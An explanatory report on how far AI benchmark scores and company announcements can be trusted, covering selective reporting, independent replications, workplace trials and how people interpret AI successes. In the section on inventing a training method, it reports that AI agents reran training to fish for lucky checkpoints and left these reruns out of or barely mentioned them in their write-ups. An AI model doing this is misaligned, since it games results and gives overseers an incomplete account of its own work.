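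The lead counts as convincing if this chance is at most 5%. The largest number of versions that meets this condition depends on the correlation *ρ*, so the result is a curve. For example, the lead might remain convincing with up to 17 hidden versions if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve does not estimate how many versions the company actually tried.

The correlation is hard to measure even when the versions are public. Yang and Chen looked at five versions of a small Qwen model on two tests, one with 14,042 general-knowledge questions and one with 1,319 arithmetic problems. When they pooled all the questions, the correlation between versions was about 0.90. But the leaderboard they were studying weights every test equally, so luck on a small test matters more. The arithmetic test accounted for about 91% of the variance in the combined score, and the correlation between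 combined scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when they treated luck as varying by whole subject, such as law or chemistry, instead of by single question. For Alder's ten versions, correlations of 0.46 and 0.92 would mean gains of 2.3 and 0.9 points.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, using data on 395 models and 28,659 questions. They checked 394 claims that a model was better than the next one down from another developer. Even without adjusting for hidden versions, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support. A lead must be at least 1.64 times its standard error to pass the usual test, and the median lead was 0.17 times its standard error.

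The weakest of the three claims that passed would fail if the company had tried just three versions. The claim for the top-ranked model would still pass with 13 to 17 hidden versions at correlations of 0.42 to 0.56, but it would need a correlation of at least 0.69 to pass with 27, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena. Further allowances for uncertainty raise the required correlation to 0.85. The third claim, with a lead of 3.26 standard errors, passed with 27 versions under a simple correction that requires no assumption about correlation.

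The ranking still has some meaning despite the 391 failures. Neighbors among almost 400 models are bound to be close, but a model near the top can still be clearly better than one in the middle. However, headlines are usually about neighbors, as when a new model takes first place from the previous leader. For most such claims on this leaderboard, the ordinary margin of error was a bigger problem than hidden selection.

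### Which benchmarks developers leave out

Choosing which benchmarks to publish inflates results much as choosing among versions does. Suppose Alder's model and its main rival are equally good on average over nine benchmarks, but Alder's lead varies from one benchmark to the next with a standard deviation of 4 points. If Alder publishes only its three best benchmarks, readers will see an average lead of about 4 points. Testing both models on new questions in those three areas would not remove this lead, because Alder's model may really be better there. The lead is misleading only if readers take it to mean that Alder's model is better overall.

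To study such omissions, researchers need to know what a company could have published. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the main launch tables of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 for seven well-known families of tests of how well models use long documents. None appeared in any of the four tables, although all four included coding tests. Elsewhere, DeepSeek had reported one result from the missing tests for an unfinished version of its model, and GLM's developer had reported two for a small experimental model.

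The researchers then ran their own test on these models and five others, hiding a school arithmetic problem in a long text. When the surrounding text consisted of other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash, one of the earlier models, solved 96% of problems at the end of a text of about 64,000 tokens (word fragments) but only 8% in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 100% at the end and 68% in the middle, and the other three new models did almost as well in the middle as at the end. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four new models did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 percentage points depending on the model and the length of the text.

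So the launch tables left out an area in which the models had real weaknesses, though some had improved greatly. This does not show that the companies were hiding anything, since several of the missing tests are old and a company may skip a test because its customers care more about coding. Each result is also based on only 50 problems.

Independent tests sometimes give lower scores than developers report. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a 2023 test of Google's Gemini on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, in which outside researchers got 65.2%, compared with the 71.8% Google had reported. They also note that developers sometimes build their own benchmarks, as Anthropic did with BioMysteryBench, a biology test it used for Claude Fable 5.

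A developer must also choose which scores to show for its rivals. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in one week of September 2026. Many of the rivals' scores came from other companies' announcements or public leaderboards. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Claude Opus 5 had 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables but 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, Anthropic listed Opus 5 at 26.9% and Meta listed it at 50.3%.

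Meta's table was less favorable to Opus 5 on the first test and far more favorable on the second, so the differences do not simply reflect each company making its rivals look bad. Marie suspects differences in scaffold, budget, scoring or benchmark version. He doesn't object to reusing published scores under the same conditions, but he complains that a company may carefully tune the setup for its own model and compare the result with an older score that a rival got with less effort.

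### FrontierMath and o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI had not yet disclosed that it had funded the benchmark. It also had access to the problems and solutions, except for about 50 problems that Epoch AI was holding back for independent testing.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath and got a score of about 10%, roughly 15 points below the December score. Luck cannot explain that gap. The version of FrontierMath in use in December had 180 problems, so a score of 25% has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and picking the best of ten independent tries would add only about 5 points.

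Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems, since Epoch AI's own test used a later version of the set with 290 problems. The released model was also not the one from December. OpenAI had tuned it for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower figure, close to Epoch AI's, but the higher one made the headlines.

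Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The 25% may well have been an accurate score for a system that cost much more to run than the one customers received. The undisclosed funding and access still mattered because readers had to rely on OpenAI's word about a test they thought was independent.

### Do reported benchmarks give inflated scores?

These cases show that selection happens, but they were themselves selected for being striking. Ho and colleagues used their combined scale of AI capability to look for a general effect. They classed a benchmark as reported if at least one of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from nine reported benchmarks and once from ten that none of the eight had reported. All 19 benchmarks dated from 2024 or later, which kept the two groups similar in difficulty.

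Models looked better on the reported benchmarks by an average of 0.12 units, or between two and three months of progress at the best models' rate of about 0.55 units a year. The researchers also divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance produced a gap as large. These frequencies, or p-values, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. By the usual standard of 0.05, the researchers found no significant evidence that developers were tuning models for the benchmarks they report or choosing benchmarks strategically.

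With so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers don't estimate its statistical power, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size, but their p-values allow a rough estimate. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, only a gap of about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, would have counted as significant. The test would usually have missed a true inflation of three months.

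The classification also makes the comparison less precise, because a benchmark counts as reported for every model even if only one company ever published a score on it. The test therefore can't detect when a company leaves out a benchmark its rivals report. It would have been more likely to detect large, general inflation, so the result counts against the strongest form of the overstatement view, in which recent progress mostly reflects what companies choose to measure and publish. The result is one average for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether inflation is growing.

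### Learning from a success when failures go unreported

Suppose a company announces that its AI agent planned and ran a chemistry experiment without help. A reader assumes the agent is either strong and succeeds half the time, or weak and succeeds 5% of the time, and initially gives a 20% chance that it is strong. If the company tried only once, the success is ten times as likely with a strong agent as with a weak one (0.5 / 0.05), so the reader should raise that 20% to about 71%.

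If the company kept trying and announced any success, the reader has learned only that at least one attempt worked. For an agent that succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, strong agent | Chance, weak agent | Odds in favor of "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 4.3 to 1 |
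| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 |

With 50 attempts, the announcement should raise the reader's estimate only from 20% to about 21%, but the video of the successful run would look the same however many attempts there were.

Readers usually don't know how many attempts were made. Suppose this reader thinks the company is equally likely to have tried once or 50 times, whichever kind of agent it has. Averaging the two cases, the chance of an announcement is 75% for a strong agent and about 49% for a weak one, so the odds in favor of "strong" are only about 1.5 to 1. Even a 50% chance that the company hid a long search removes most of the announcement's value as evidence.

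A full count would be much more informative. If the company reported 3 successes in 50 attempts, the reader could be almost certain that the agent was weak, and if it reported 25, just as certain that the agent was strong. The count matters less when a single success is valuable in itself, as with a correct proof of an open mathematical problem, but it still helps the reader estimate how many attempts the next success is likely to take.

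The same arithmetic applies to failures. A critic who tries 50 questions on a model and posts the one absurd answer shows very little about how often the model fails. If a good model fails 5% of the time and a bad one 50%, the odds in the table stay the same, except that they are now the odds that the model is bad.

### What silence should mean

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume a product's quality is as low as possible when the seller says nothing about it.

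Suppose six companies have tax models that score 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on the same test. Each company knows its own score, while buyers know the six scores but not which company has which. If no company publishes, buyers will assume that each model is average, at 65, so the companies with 70, 80 and 90 benefit from publishing. Buyers then know that the remaining companies have 40, 50 or 60, an average of 50, so the company with 60 publishes too. The average falls to 45, which gives the company with 50 a reason to publish. Only the company with 40 gains nothing by publishing, and buyers can work out its score because it is the only one left.

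The argument holds only if companies can publish at no cost and cannot lie, and if buyers know that each company has a score. The last condition often fails in AI, because a company may never have run a given test, and readers cannot distinguish that from a bad result. Developers also choose from hundreds of benchmarks, so leaving one out of an announcement means little. An omission is more suspicious when the company reported the test for its previous model, or when all its rivals report it. Even then, the company may have left the test out because it had become too easy.

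People tend not to be suspicious enough when information is withheld. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. First players usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. When they stayed silent, second players guessed too high on average, so first players earned more by hiding low numbers.

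Benjamin Enke found a related mistake in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020). Participants had to estimate an average from several numbers, but a computer showed them mostly numbers that agreed with their first guess. They knew how the computer chose which numbers to show, so they could have worked out that the missing ones tended to point the other way. Many still based their estimate only on the numbers they saw.

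Neither experiment involved AI, and people who follow the field closely may be more skeptical than laboratory volunteers. But Jin, Luca and Martin found that players became better at interpreting silence when they learned the secret number after each round. People who read AI announcements seldom get such feedback, because the scores companies leave out rarely become public.

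## Whether high scores carry over to real work

Even if a company tests its model on new questions, publishes every result and compares the model with the right people, readers still won't know whether it can do those people's work. To find out, researchers have to watch models, or people using them, do that work.

### Why exams predict people's work better than a model's

An exam tests a few of the skills a job needs. TaxCheck, the invented tax benchmark, tests knowledge of tax rules, but an accountant also has to notice when a client has forgotten to mention a rental property. Employers can still learn something from a person's score on an exam like this because, as Mitchell observed, people who have one skill tend to have related ones.

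Suppose a psychologist measures both skills in a large group of accountants, in standard deviations from the average, and finds a correlation of *r*. If both skills follow a bell curve, the best guess at how well an accountant who scores *z* on the exam works with clients is *r* × *z*. With a correlation of 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average on the exam is probably about one above average with clients. But that correlation was measured in accountants and may not hold for Alder's model, which learned tax rules from text and has never dealt with a client. The model could be two standard deviations above the average accountant on the exam and three below with clients, a combination almost no person has.

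Even among people, the link between test scores and job performance is moderate. In 2022, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues pooled decades of research on hiring and estimated a correlation of 0.40 between tests of job knowledge and later job performance. At that level, the tests accounted for about 16% (0.40 squared) of the variation in performance.

Skills are also somewhat correlated across AI models, since a single capability number explained most of the variation in Ho and colleagues' benchmark scores. A test can therefore show which of two models is likely to be more useful at work but still be a poor guide to how either compares with an employee.

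### How benchmark designers support their claims

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the review of construct validity that Branford and Kraft cite. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models, which left 2,189. A language model and then human reviewers narrowed these to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 specialists answered 21 questions about each.

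Only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition of the ability they were testing. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. About 38% took at least some questions from human exams and other existing sources. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, but only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. When two specialists reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. The papers date from 2024 or earlier and do not include tests that AI companies published on their own websites.

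The review gives an example of how a human exam can mislead when used to test a language model. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A student who does well on it can also multiply large numbers, given time. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

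### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

Andrew Bean also led a trial testing whether a chatbot's medical knowledge helps the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain short descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say what condition might be responsible and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine.

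When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The group without the chatbots did better at naming conditions and about as well at choosing an action.

In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people left important details out of their first message to the chatbot. Information in the chatbot's replies was also lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of conversations, but often alongside wrong ones, and users had to choose between them. The team also tried having another AI model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants and poorly predicted their results, so testing a public chatbot with simulated patients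 alone, though cheaper, would have missed the problem.

The volunteers were not ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer model that asks more questions might close much of the gap. The 94.9% was also a fair and useful measure of how the models do when someone gives them a complete description of the case, as a doctor could.

### Experienced programmers with and without AI

Experts can also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source software developers. The developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in, and 3.7 Sonnet had scored above 60% on SWE-bench Verified. The developers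 expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026).

That result soon became outdated. METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both margins of error include zero, running from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

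METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI, and that AI makes no difference to seven of them but cuts the other three to one hour each. AI then reduces the total from 40 hours to 31, a saving of 22.5%. If the developer holds back those three tasks, the trial will show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work without AI.

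A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits this explanation but does not prove it. It estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up, and those were the ones they were most likely to hold back.

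METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI and the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The better model did make people more productive in this study, but it was a small pilot on a task with a single number to improve. It also compared two models with each other, so it does not show how fast people would have been without AI.

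### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified judges bug fixes by automated tests, but the people who maintain a software project also want code that others can read and that fits the rest of the program. In March, METR (2026) reported that maintainers who reviewed fixes by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The four reviewers worked on three of the benchmark's projects and looked at 296 contributions, according to The Decoder.

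If that rate applied to a model that scores 60%, maintainers would accept its first attempt on about 30% of the tasks. METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on what the agents could do, because they had no chance to read reviewers' comments and try again, as human programmers do. The rate might also not be half for newer models, which may write tidier code or may just have become better at passing tests.

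Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) defends the benchmark as a reliable indicator of coding ability and of AI's effect on software engineering. As evidence, it reports that most people its author meets at leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI, and increasingly use it to write tests and check code. These people work where AI is most popular, but they would be unlikely to rely on it for their daily work if the benchmark gains were imaginary. Their experience is compatible with METR's result, because an agent whose first attempt is acceptable 30% of the time can save an engineer many hours if the engineer can spot the bad attempts quickly.

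Records of finished work suggest the same thing. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted into the public code of its coding tool, Codex, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours. Because OpenAI had accepted all of these changes, the results don't include work that maintainers would reject. However, the hours are only AI estimates, and a company building a coding agent is likely to be unusually good at using one.

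### Office tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's GDPval is closer to ordinary office work than most benchmarks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work in 44 occupations. A typical task is to produce a document such as a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In September 2025, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 38.8%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

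Models from the same period did much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025. The index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated videos and small games. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

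GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval and 1.7% on the freelance projects partly because the freelance projects were longer. Half of them took a person more than 11.5 hours, while GDPval tasks took about seven on average. Many also required video, sound or three-dimensional models, and the agents often handed in damaged or incomplete files. Better tools for opening and checking such files could raise the score without any change to the model. The scores also measure different things, since a model that can match an expert's report may not be able to match a finished building design. Agents have improved so much since 2025 that the 2.5% is no longer a useful estimate of what they can do.

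Both tests leave out some of the hardest parts of work. Each GDPval task specifies what to produce and includes the relevant files. When OpenAI's researchers cut some of that context from the instructions, GPT-5 did worse. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client. A test made of real tasks may not be representative, because its designers have to choose tasks that evaluators can package and grade.

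More recently, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The tasks came from one research organization, and a draft that falls short of an employee's standard can still save the employee time. But the result shows that a model could lead the benchmarks in late 2026 and still need someone to finish its work.

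### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

A score of 80% does not tell a manager which tasks to hand over. METR tries to give a more practical answer with its time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. The length is how long a human expert needs, and has nothing to do with how long the agent works. To calculate it, METR records which tasks an agent completes and fits a curve that can be written as

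*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on tasks of 2 hours, so its 80% time horizon is a quarter of its 50% one.

A model can consistently succeed at some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A user who knew which tasks it could do reliably could get far more out of it than its average success rate suggests.

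The measure has become less precise as models have improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The margin of error runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. *How to game the METR plot* noted that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time. These were mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning tasks, which AI companies train their models to do anyway.

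The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

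Horizons rise with ordinary benchmark scores, closely enough that some forecasters use one to estimate the other. This supports the trend view's claim that the scores reflect a shared ability. But most of METR's tasks are also tests, with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR says its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on a set of checks. METR also takes its human times from skilled people new to the project, who need longer than regular team members, so a task it counts as eight hours might take a regular member two.

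*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measure by adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models kept improving on tasks with answers that software can check. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

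### AI agents at work inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe how agents do on work that nobody designed as a test. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents given tasks by the company's researchers finished them without further human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports.

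Some of the increase may have come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed too. The October rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% of the tasks to 40%, overall success would rise from about 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's increase was twice that large, and benchmarks, contests and METR's pilot all show better models, so a change in the mix is unlikely to explain all of it.

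The researchers value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the leading agents. In interviews, researchers also complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped with key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

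Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's two October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, gives a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Both are far shorter than the horizons of leading models on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison, using benchmark scores to project an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for its real work and 177 times Google's, which implies company figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when the projections are for the models the companies were using.

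Naam is right that benchmark horizons don't show how long a job a company can hand over, but the 80% horizon makes the gap look especially large. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours on clear tasks. If 15% of real requests are impossible as written, the 50% horizon falls to 5.6 hours and the 80% horizon falls to 30 minutes, even though the agent is as capable as before and a human would fail at the impossible requests too. At the 50% level, OpenAI's 2.2 hours is about a fifth of the 12 hours METR estimated for the older Opus 4.6, and part of that gap comes from measuring human time differently.

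### Inventing a training method

OpenAI's figures come from tasks that researchers chose to delegate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether agents could do a whole research project, from the first idea to the write-up. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and told them to invent a better way of training a language model. It compared their results with SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

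Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement by a generous count, or 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Sol seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models then reran nearly identical training several times and benefited from the luckiest results. Companies can report selectively in the same way with different versions of a model. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model) but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all. Anyone using these agents for research would have had to check everything they did.

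Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper came closer to matching it but fell short, so implementing a known idea was also difficult. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting the method's source.

Epoch AI based the test on one invention that had worked. Most human researchers who try to improve on a strong method also fail, and Epoch AI did not give a group of them the same computing time. The 15% therefore shows that the agents fell short of one successful team, but not how they compare with a typical one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report a similar outcome. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists a lack of creativity and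 judgment among agents' current limitations, and leaves open how quickly more targeted training and better scaffolds could overcome them.

### Work for which scores have been a fair guide

High scores have carried over best to self-contained tasks whose results are easy to check. A programmer can ask an AI agent to fix a bug or speed up a script, run the tests and discard a bad attempt. Models with higher scores have been more useful for such work, even though the scores overstate how often a first attempt is good enough. Mathematics is an even better example, because a computer can check a proof, and models that did well in contests went on to solve open problems.

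Scores have less reliably predicted how well models produce reports, spreadsheets and other office documents. Models now match experts on many of GDPval's tasks, but only after someone has gathered the files and described the job. At Epoch AI, the best models still fell short of an employee. Models do not always do well even when their results can be checked. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only a quarter of the tasks that involved code for running finished models, although they could write many other kinds of code well.

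Exam scores have poorly predicted how well chatbots help laypeople who do not know which details matter, and how well AI does work that depends on choosing a good question or recognizing a good idea. A hospital that wants a chatbot for patients should test it with patients. A company that wants an AI researcher should give it a project whose outcome the company's own researchers can judge.

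## What people conclude from AI successes and failures

Most people form their views of AI from the few results they happen to see. They read that a model passed the bar exam, or a friend sends them a screenshot of ChatGPT miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) presents a model of how people reason from such results and tests it in three experiments.

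### How human projection works

The model starts with how people judge one another. They assume that each person has a certain level of ability in a field such as mathematics, and that the chance of solving a problem rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A success is therefore stronger evidence of high ability when the problem is hard, and a failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the problem is easy.

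Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 10%. The teacher then sees the student attempt one problem.

| Result | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | New estimate that the student is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | 55% |
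| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | 9% |

The teacher started at 50%, so the hard success and the easy failure change the estimate most.

This is sound reasoning about students. It can go wrong with an AI, because people know roughly how hard a task is for other people but seldom how hard it is for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people mix the two:

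*d* = *λh* + (1 − *λ*)*a*

where *d* is how hard people think the task is for the AI, *h* is how hard it is for people, *a* is how hard it really is for the AI, and *λ* is the strength of human projection, from 0 to 1. If 10% of people fail a task and the AI fails it half the time, someone with a *λ* of 1 will expect the AI to fail only 10% of the time. When it does fail, they will treat the result like the student's easy failure and conclude that the AI is weak in general.

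Most milestones are successes at things people find hard, and many of the AI mistakes that people share are failures at things they find easy. If the model is right, both should influence opinion more than a representative sample of results would, especially since people tend not to account for results they aren't shown.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

In their first experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, while the average person solved 67%. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the problems wrong however hard people found them.

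Participants tried ten problems themselves, and 222 of them estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved each one, while 911 made the same estimate for ChatGPT. They received a small payment for accuracy. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, estimates fell by about 6.7 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate barely changed with how many people failed. Participants gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

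The gentler slope for ChatGPT might mean people only partly project human difficulty onto it. But it might also mean they think machines are better than people at mathematics in general, which would raise all their estimates and leave less room for a decline. Among participants judging a person, the most optimistic tenth had a slope of −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT.

Participants next estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw its result on a different problem, and revised their estimate. Dreyfuss and Raux's fitted slopes imply that seeing ChatGPT solve a typical hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered them by about five points more than seeing it fail a hard one. The evidence that hard successes impress people is therefore stronger than the evidence that easy failures put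 them off. The design may explain part of this difference, because participants were always predicting the result on a hard problem, so a hard success may have seemed more relevant than an easy failure.

These results show that people relied on how hard tasks are for humans to predict how ChatGPT would perform, even though this was useless for predicting it. They are no guide to what current models can do, because ChatGPT has improved enormously since 2023. People may also rely on human difficulty less now that more of them use chatbots regularly. Projecting human difficulty onto AI can be partly right. On METR's tasks, for example, AI agents succeed less often as the time a human expert needs gets longer.

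### Deciding what to delegate

Dreyfuss and Raux's model predicts that projection can keep people from correcting their first impressions of an AI as they work with it. An employer who projects fully might try an AI on tasks that people find hard. If it beats the staff, the employer concludes that it is more able than they are and must be better at the easy tasks too. If it does worse, the employer stops using it and sees no further evidence. Either way, the employer never settles on using AI for only some of the work. When the AI improves over time, the model predicts that such employers will adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

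To test this, the researchers created an easy set of problems, which people solved 78% of the time, and a hard set, which they solved 23% of the time. They fixed the AI's success rate at 66% on both. Participants assigned 60 practice problems to a person or the AI, one at a time, and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then decided who would solve ten new problems from each set. The best strategy, giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, would average 14.4 correct answers out of 20.

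One group of 59 participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Another group of 58 met the same AI as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both sets, compared with 15% in the black-box group, and 55% made the best choice, compared with 73%. The AI's success rate was the same in both groups, so its presentation changed people's decisions.

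These groups were small. An earlier sample of 309 people were also less likely to give everything to the AI when it was a black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. The researchers suspected that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labeled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the later groups. They had also chosen the success rates to make overuse likely. Overuse did fairly little harm here, since giving everything to the AI lost an average of 1.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 4.3 for giving everything to people.

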